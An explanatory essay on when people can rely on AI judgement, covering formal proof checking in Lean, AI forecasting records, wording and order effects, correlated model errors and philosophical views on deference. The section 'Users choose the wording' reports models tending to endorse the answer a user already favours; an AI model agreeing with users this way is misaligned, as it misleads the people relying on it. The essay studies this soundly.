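Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless author might write "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This faulty version is easy to disprove, and Lean would accept the disproof. A reader who looked only at the theorem's name might conclude that Fermat was wrong.

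Somebody therefore has to judge whether the formal statement is equivalent to the ordinary one, much as experimenters have to do with two wordings of a question. This is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. For example, an AI wrote a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena had found nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

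Lean code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, the code did not even state the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

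A few other checks require less mathematical judgement. Someone independent should run the code, which for Fermat's Last Theorem required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. They should also confirm that the author has not added an axiom that assumes the result or left gaps that Lean accepts without proof. GeekRadar cites a public report that the four-dimensional proof passes both tests. Lean itself has also had at least one bug that could let an invalid proof through.

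### Applying a record to other questions and newer models

A forecasting record becomes weaker evidence as new questions become less like the scored ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. But AI systems did significantly worse about a year earlier when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

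People who want policy advice usually need a forecast of what a policy would cause, which is harder still. If a party tends to win when the economy is already bad, a forecaster could correctly predict a bad economy after its victory even though the party didn't cause it. Nobody can replay an election with a different winner, so the institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. The results may not carry over fully to real economies, but they could at least show whether a system confuses causes with correlations.

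Forecasts about AI itself have also been poor. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. These repeated underestimates suggest that good general forecasters have a particular problem with this subject.

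The wording of a question can also put it outside what an AI system's forecasting record covers. ForecastBench has a question about riots in the Philippines, but a user might ask whether the country is becoming less stable. The system could answer the riot question instead, and its record would then be relevant, but that record is not evidence that the number of riots is a good measure of stability. Choosing the right question to forecast is a separate skill, much like writing the right statement in Lean.

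Records of older versions are useful but soon go out of date. GPT-4 scored 0.131 on ForecastBench and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 (lower is better), so a newer model may well be better overall, though it may not be better on every kind of question. A forecasting system can also change while its underlying model stays the same. Cassi, for example, changed how its system gathers and organises information between January and July 2026. ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new entry because accuracy can't be estimated reliably sooner. A system that forecasts events ten years away will probably be obsolete before anyone can score those forecasts. Testing its successor on old questions is risky because the successor may have learned the outcomes in training.

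A formal proof does not go out of date in this way. The disproof of the four-dimensional conjecture will remain valid after OpenAI replaces the model that found it. But it is only limited evidence that the model's unchecked proofs are reliable, and much weaker evidence that its medical or legal advice would be.

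## When an AI system's judgement deserves reliance

For most questions people ask AI systems, there is no proof that software can check and no later event that shows whether a forecast was right. A patient who asks about an operation, or a tenant who asks whether a landlord has broken the law, must decide without either kind of evidence whether to rely on the answer. Two arguments about that decision draw on framing and order effects and reach opposite conclusions.

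### Two opposite arguments

The sceptical argument extends the case against human experts to AI systems.

1. Irrelevant changes in wording or order change AI systems' judgements.
2. A source whose judgements change in this way is unreliable.
3. Nobody should rely on an unreliable source.
4. So nobody should rely on AI systems' judgements.

The first premise is true of most systems that researchers have tested, although wording hardly affected reasoning models' choices between gambles. The second premise is the weakest. Anna, the imaginary adviser whose answers flipped on 10 per cent of questions, was still right 95 per cent of the time, and the same could be true of a model. If an AI forecaster scores well, it does so despite any errors that wording caused. The third premise needs an exception for answers that somebody can check, since a mathematician loses little by using an unreliable system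 if Lean rejects its bad proofs.

The parity argument defends AI systems by comparing them with people.

1. Irrelevant changes in wording or order change human experts' judgements about as much as AI systems'.
2. People are right to rely on human experts.
3. If people are right to rely on one source despite a fault, they are right to rely on any other source with the same fault.
4. So people are right to rely on AI systems.

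The third premise is the weakest here. Framing affects lay people about as much as doctors, so by the same reasoning a patient who is right to rely on a doctor would also be right to rely on a stranger in the waiting room. People have other reasons to trust doctors, such as their training, their exams and colleagues who see their mistakes. Showing that doctors and AI systems share a fault answers one objection to the systems without giving anyone a reason to believe them.

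The parity argument is much stronger if it starts from accuracy. If a system is as accurate as good experts on a given kind of question, and is no more affected by wording than they are, refusing to rely on it while relying on them would be a double standard. But evidence of accuracy is in some ways harder to apply to AI systems, because they differ from human experts in who words the questions, how independent their errors are and how evenly their abilities are spread.

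### Users choose the wording

Doctors can ask their own questions, examine the patient and ignore a hint such as "It's only a strain, isn't it?" A model usually answers the question as the user typed it, and many users already favour an answer. The open models in Kim and colleagues' study were right more often when the question named the correct answer than when it named a wrong one.

When a model tends to agree with users, they learn more from its disagreement than from its agreement. Suppose a user's first guess is right half the time, and the user asks a model to confirm it. If the model endorses 90 per cent of right guesses and 50 per cent of wrong ones, it is right 70 per cent of the time. Of every 100 guesses, it endorses 45 right ones and 25 wrong ones, so an endorsed guess has a 64 per cent chance of being right. It rejects 5 right guesses and 25 wrong ones, so a rejected guess has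 an 83 per cent chance of being wrong.

Users can also keep rewording a question until they like the answer. If each wording has an independent 20 per cent chance of producing the answer they want, five wordings have a 67 per cent chance of producing it at least once. Patients can shop around for doctors too, but each extra opinion takes time and often costs money. Rewording can also help users find mistakes if they phrase the question in the way least favourable to their own view.

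### Copies of one model share their errors

Agreement between three conversations with the same model adds much less evidence than agreement between three doctors, even if the doctors' errors overlap. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70. By the formula for correlated judges, the ten copies were worth only 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Groups of 5 to 40 copies were right 66 to 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy at 70 per cent.

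Errors were less similar between models from different developers. Their correlation was 0.40, which would make ten such models equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers that graders prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. All the models were fairly small by current standards, and questions about popular misconceptions may produce more shared errors than most other questions.

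*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This measure overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common. If two forecasters independently give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, their errors are identical whichever way it lands, although neither has made a mistake.

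*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can be right or wrong together more often than chance predicts simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of easy questions and 50 per cent of hard ones correctly, with half the questions of each kind. Each model's overall accuracy is 70 per cent, so if difficulty made no difference, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58 per cent of questions. With the difference in difficulty, the figure is 66 per cent, even though neither model's errors influence the other's.

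On the hard questions, the two models are right only half the time when they agree, the same as either model alone. A user who knew only that both models were 70 per cent accurate overall might calculate that they are right 84 per cent of the time when they agree, which is too high for these questions.

Models can also agree with one another and disagree with experts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) found that leading models matched experts' ratings of news sources much less closely than a system built around the experts' own standards did. Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, the company that developed the system, so they have an interest in this result.

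### Strong on one task and weak on a similar one

Human experts are uneven too. An auditor may check unpaid bills well but miss fraud, for example. But human weaknesses are more predictable than those of AI systems, because a person who can do one task can usually do another that looks almost the same, and it is less safe to assume this of an AI system.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared people's moral ratings with those of four language models. On 30 published scenarios, the models' ratings closely matched people's. The researchers then changed a few words in ways that altered the meaning. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two about equally. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are old, and newer ones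 may well rate the two campaigns differently.

The result also shows a weakness in tests that only count flips. A model that ignored the difference between "rightfully" and "wrongfully" would look stable in such a test. Testers therefore need some pairs of questions that should get the same answer and others that should get different answers.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, warn against inferring broad competence from success on a narrow task. They argue that displaying a model's reasoning encourages this mistake, because the text resembles a person thinking. They also cite a systematic review of studies that claimed AI had outperformed clinicians. Very few of those studies had a design that could support the claim. Even a well-designed study would establish the system's accuracy only on the cases it covered.

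### Thousands of tests at low cost

People can test AI systems far more thoroughly than they can test human experts. A doctor answering 1,000 pairs of reworded cases would tire and start to recognise them. A model can answer each version in a new conversation, without seeing the other. If its answer changes in 20 per cent of 1,000 varied pairs, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 18 points for 20 pairs.

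In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) collected 1.35 million responses to 20 moral dilemmas from ten models in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning the models could do. In a question such as "Do you approve? Yes or no", choosing "yes" means approving, using the word "yes" and picking the option printed first. Huang varied these features separately and found some bias in every configuration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was strongly biased towards the word "no" and more weakly towards the option printed last.

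Even a large number of tests can miss a bias if they are poorly designed. A common check is to ask whether a model approves of an action and then whether it opposes it. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning would pass this check, because the wording "yes" or "no" made little difference to its choices on average. But when Huang replaced those words with neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed a clear preference, which the common check had hidden, for whichever label meant agreeing with the question.

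More responses don't necessarily make the results more general. Huang's main analysis covers only 18 dilemmas, so it gives precise results for those but much less information about others. The tested system must also match the one people use. Huang reports that one model's behaviour changed although its name did not. In Bose's experiment on the disease problem, adding a sentence that described the model as sceptical cut its choices of the certain option from nearly all to about half when the prompt did not name the experiment.

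### Hauswald on artificial epistemic authorities

An epistemic authority is a source whose word deserves special weight because it is better placed than the listener to know the subject. The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that AI systems can be such authorities. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, describes the problem Hauswald wanted to solve. On the standard view, an authority must know or understand more than a novice. Knowledge requires beliefs, and language models apparently have none, so they can't be authorities. Yet people's relationship with language models closely resembles a novice's relationship with an expert.

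Hauswald considers three responses: denying that the models are authorities, granting that they have beliefs, or changing the standard view. He chooses the third. On his account, deferring to an AI system means treating its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. The outputs can be such signs only if they are reliably related to the truth.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's account makes almost anything reliable an authority. A tree's rings, for example, would be an authority on its age. Bell prefers to leave the definition of authority unchanged and treat AI systems as if they were human witnesses, as long as the differences don't affect the question at hand. The tree rings are an awkward example for Hauswald's use of the word "authority", but they don't show that his account gives bad advice about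 what to believe, since someone who wants to know a tree's age should trust its rings.

Mizrahi also objects that language models are "bullshit machines", in the philosophical sense that they produce text without regard for whether it is true, and that they can't take responsibility for what they say. But a thermometer has no regard for the truth and still gives accurate readings, so we still have to test whether a model's outputs are reliable. Responsibility matters more, because experts who may lose their licence have a reason to be careful, and their clients can hold them to account. Even so, responsibility is at most indirect evidence that an answer is correct.

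Some philosophers separate authority from expertise. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that high accuracy does not make an AI system a genuine expert, and that it can have only a weak form of authority, in certain contexts. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) defends comparing AI to experts, but only as a reason to think that AI can be a source of authority. These philosophers could disagree about whether a system is an expert and still agree, after looking at its results, that a doctor should use it.

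### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

If an AI system is an authority on some question, the user has to decide what to do with their own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons, a view known as preemptionism. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the same view for AI systems and then rejects it.

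The main argument for preemptionism is based on track records. Suppose a model is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions, a user is right on 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. The two will disagree on 34 questions in every 100, and the model will be right on 27 of those. If the user always follows the model, they will be right on 90 questions. If they overrule it in a random half of the disagreements, they will be right on only 80.

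However, a user who weighs both opinions correctly will also follow the model every time, because it is right in most disagreements. Their confidence should depend on whether they agree with the model, which has a 79 per cent chance of being right after a disagreement and about 95 per cent after an agreement. A user who discards their own opinion will be 90 per cent confident either way, and so overconfident when they disagree with the model and underconfident when they agree. The track-record argument is therefore a good reason not to overrate one's own opinion, but it doesn't show that one should ignore it.

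Lange has three objections to preemptionism about AI. People may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know. They may also become trapped in a system that shapes what they read and believe, because AI lacks the signs, such as hesitation or incoherence, that help people notice a failing human expert. Finally, people who give up their own reasons may get none in return, since many systems provide only an output.

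The last two objections apply less well to language models than to the image classifiers Lange often has in mind. Language models readily give reasons, although Lack and colleagues warn that these may not reflect how the model produced its answer. Rewording a question can also reveal incoherence that a user would not otherwise see.

On Lange's own view, which he calls a total evidence view, an AI system's output is one reason among others. Users should defer to a system of proven reliability by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

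- **Domain mismatch:** the question is outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- **Reliability undermining:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a person or AI system of similar reliability disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

This rule is closer to preemptionism than Lange's description suggests. If none of the four conditions applies, the user defers, and the rule includes no guidance on how much weight to give their own opinion. It works best as a guide to when the user should stop and think. In 2025, Lange thought few AI systems were reliable enough for even this conditional deference, though he considered some specialised medical imaging systems close.

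### Where sensitivity to wording fits

Sensitivity to wording appears to be a systematic bias, which would put it under reliability undermining in Lange's rule. That condition is reasonable only if the bias has to be large enough to matter for the decision. Nearly every system has some bias of this kind, as do human experts, so if any amount were enough to withhold deference, the rule would require immunity and nobody would ever defer to anyone.

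A flip in the model's answer to the user's own question is different from a general tendency to flip. It is better treated as a conflict between authorities, because the two answers come from equally reliable sources. Suppose a model answers 85 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and rewording flips its answers to 10 per cent of them. A user who tries one wording should be 85 per cent confident in the answer. If the user tries both wordings and the answers agree, that confidence should rise to (85 − 5) / 90, or about 89 per cent. If the answers conflict, each has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and the user should not defer to the model.

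There can also be a domain mismatch if testers used neat textbook descriptions and the user types a rambling or leading one. A good test result is then weak evidence that the model will answer the user's question well, even if nobody has seen the model change its answer.

### A doctor with two opposite answers

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether to recommend surgery or radiation to a patient with lung cancer. The model recommends surgery if the doctor writes that 90 per cent of patients survive the first month after surgery, but radiation if the doctor writes that 10 per cent die in that month. Complete reversals like this were rare in Zhang and colleagues' study, though smaller changes were common.

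If the model had a good record on other tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, the doctor would be overreacting to stop using it altogether, which is the conclusion of the sceptical argument. The parity argument rests on the fact that the same change of wording sways many physicians. This may be a reason not to hold the model to a higher standard than a colleague, but a colleague who gave both answers in one afternoon would have to explain them. The parity argument also doesn't help the doctor choose between the two answers.

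On Hauswald's account, a model's outputs justify a belief only if they are strong enough signs of the truth. If two wordings of the same question produce conflicting recommendations, the outputs don't meet that standard, and the doctor has no reason to adopt either one. The conflict is a worse problem for preemptionists, who hold that the doctor should replace their own reasons with the model's verdict, because there are two verdicts. They can reply that the contradiction shows the model is no authority on this question, which leaves the doctor free to use their own reasons. But a doctor who had asked in only one wording would have followed the answer without discovering the contradiction.

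Under Lange's rule, the doctor should not defer to the model, because its conflicting answers are evidence of bias. The doctor should then return to the rest of the evidence. Suppose the doctor was initially 70 per cent confident that surgery was better, and that the model is normally right 85 per cent of the time.

| What the doctor asked | Confidence in surgery afterwards |
|---|---|
| Survival wording only | 93% |
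| Mortality wording only | 29% |
| Both wordings | 70% |

If the doctor asked the model using only one wording, that wording would largely decide the recommendation. Asking with both wordings brings the doctor back to 70 per cent, because the two answers cancel, assuming that each wording is equally likely to mislead the model.

But returning to their own judgement does not free doctors from the framing effect, because they have also read the figures in some wording, and the experiment on physicians suggests that wording influences their judgement. A sensible next step is to write down both the survival and the mortality figures, reconsider the case, and then give the model both figures in a new conversation, which was the most effective correction in Zhang and colleagues' study.

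The doctor might also ask the model to explain its recommendation. If the explanation mentions poor lung function, the doctor can check the patient's test results, and the finding will be relevant whether or not it influenced the model. Lack and colleagues would discourage asking for an explanation, because it can increase trust even when its content is random. Their warning is fair if the doctor treats the explanation as a record of how the model reached its answer.

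Some of the disagreement may be impossible to settle with facts alone, because the choice depends partly on the patient's preferences, which the model may not know. If it doesn't, those preferences would count as novel evidence under Lange's rule, and the doctor would have to ask about them even if the model had given the same answer twice.

### Moral and philosophical questions

Moral and philosophical questions are the hardest case, because there is no record to score the answers against. Lange's default of deferring to a system of proven reliability therefore never applies. Some philosophers still think that AI "intuitions", meaning models' immediate verdicts on thought experiments, might one day be better evidence than people's.

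Inarimori, in *Philosophical Intuitions in the Free Will Debate*, argues that AI models' judgements could deserve reliance if the models were free of the biases and misunderstandings that make people's intuitions unreliable. For example, philosophers disagree about whether anyone could be free if determinism were true, meaning that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including people's choices. Surveys of the public on this question are hard to interpret because people often misunderstand the scenario.

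*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* tested language models on such cases. The models understood determinism better than human participants did, but framing and question order still strongly affected their answers. The paper concludes that the models are not yet reliable sources of philosophical intuitions.

Even a model without these faults might give the wrong verdict. Judging a scenario well requires understanding it, but people who fully understand determinism still disagree about free will. Inarimori similarly argues that philosophers' intuitions can't settle the dispute, because it arose from their conflicting intuitions. A language model trained on both sides' writings is hardly neutral in that dispute.

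The models' training text also limits how much independent evidence they can provide. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) notes that their answers reflect the range of views in that text. If philosophers' views on the lever case depend partly on the order in which they learned the trolley cases, a model trained on their papers may reproduce the distortion, and its agreement with them would then add little evidence that they are right.

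Consistency doesn't establish that a model's judgements are correct, as Madur (2026) inadvertently shows in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* Madur gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scenarios included ten pairs of rewordings, and every model gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine pairs. Yet the models disagreed with one another on 21 of the 100 scenarios. The figures imply that they split four to one on 15 scenarios and three to two on six. If every scenario has one right answer, at least 27 (15 + 12) of the 105 verdicts on the disputed scenarios were wrong, or about a quarter.

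Madur also found that the models agreed more on the disputed scenarios when they reasoned first. However, Madur selected these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them without reasoning, so chance variation alone would probably make them agree more on a second attempt. The increase therefore may not mean that reasoning brought the models closer to one another, let alone to the truth. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement hardly changed.

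Huang's results help explain why a model can be steady on some moral questions and erratic on others. Huang first measured how strongly each model favoured one of the two actions in a dilemma, on a scale from −1 to 1, using numerical ratings instead of yes-or-no questions. The chance of choosing that action then followed a simple model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's leaning towards the action, m is how far the wording shifts that leaning in either direction, and s is how gradually the probability of choosing the action rises with the leaning. If m and s are both 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) chooses the action 73 per cent of the time under one wording and 27 per cent under the other. A model with a strong leaning (θ = 0.8) chooses it 99 per cent of the time under the first wording and 95 per cent under the second. The wording shifts the leaning by the same amount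 in both cases, but only the undecided model often changes its answer.

A flip on a moral question is therefore often a sign that the model's judgement was close, which a bare "yes" or "no" doesn't show. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it, the results closely matched the numerical ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Free answers are therefore a better way to find out a model's position than yes-or-no answers, but they are not evidence that the position is correct.

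People can still use a model's moral reasoning without deferring to its verdict. A hospital ethics committee, for example, could present a case to the model in both orders, ask for the strongest objections to the decision the committee is about to make, and judge each objection on its merits, which don't depend on the model's verdict.
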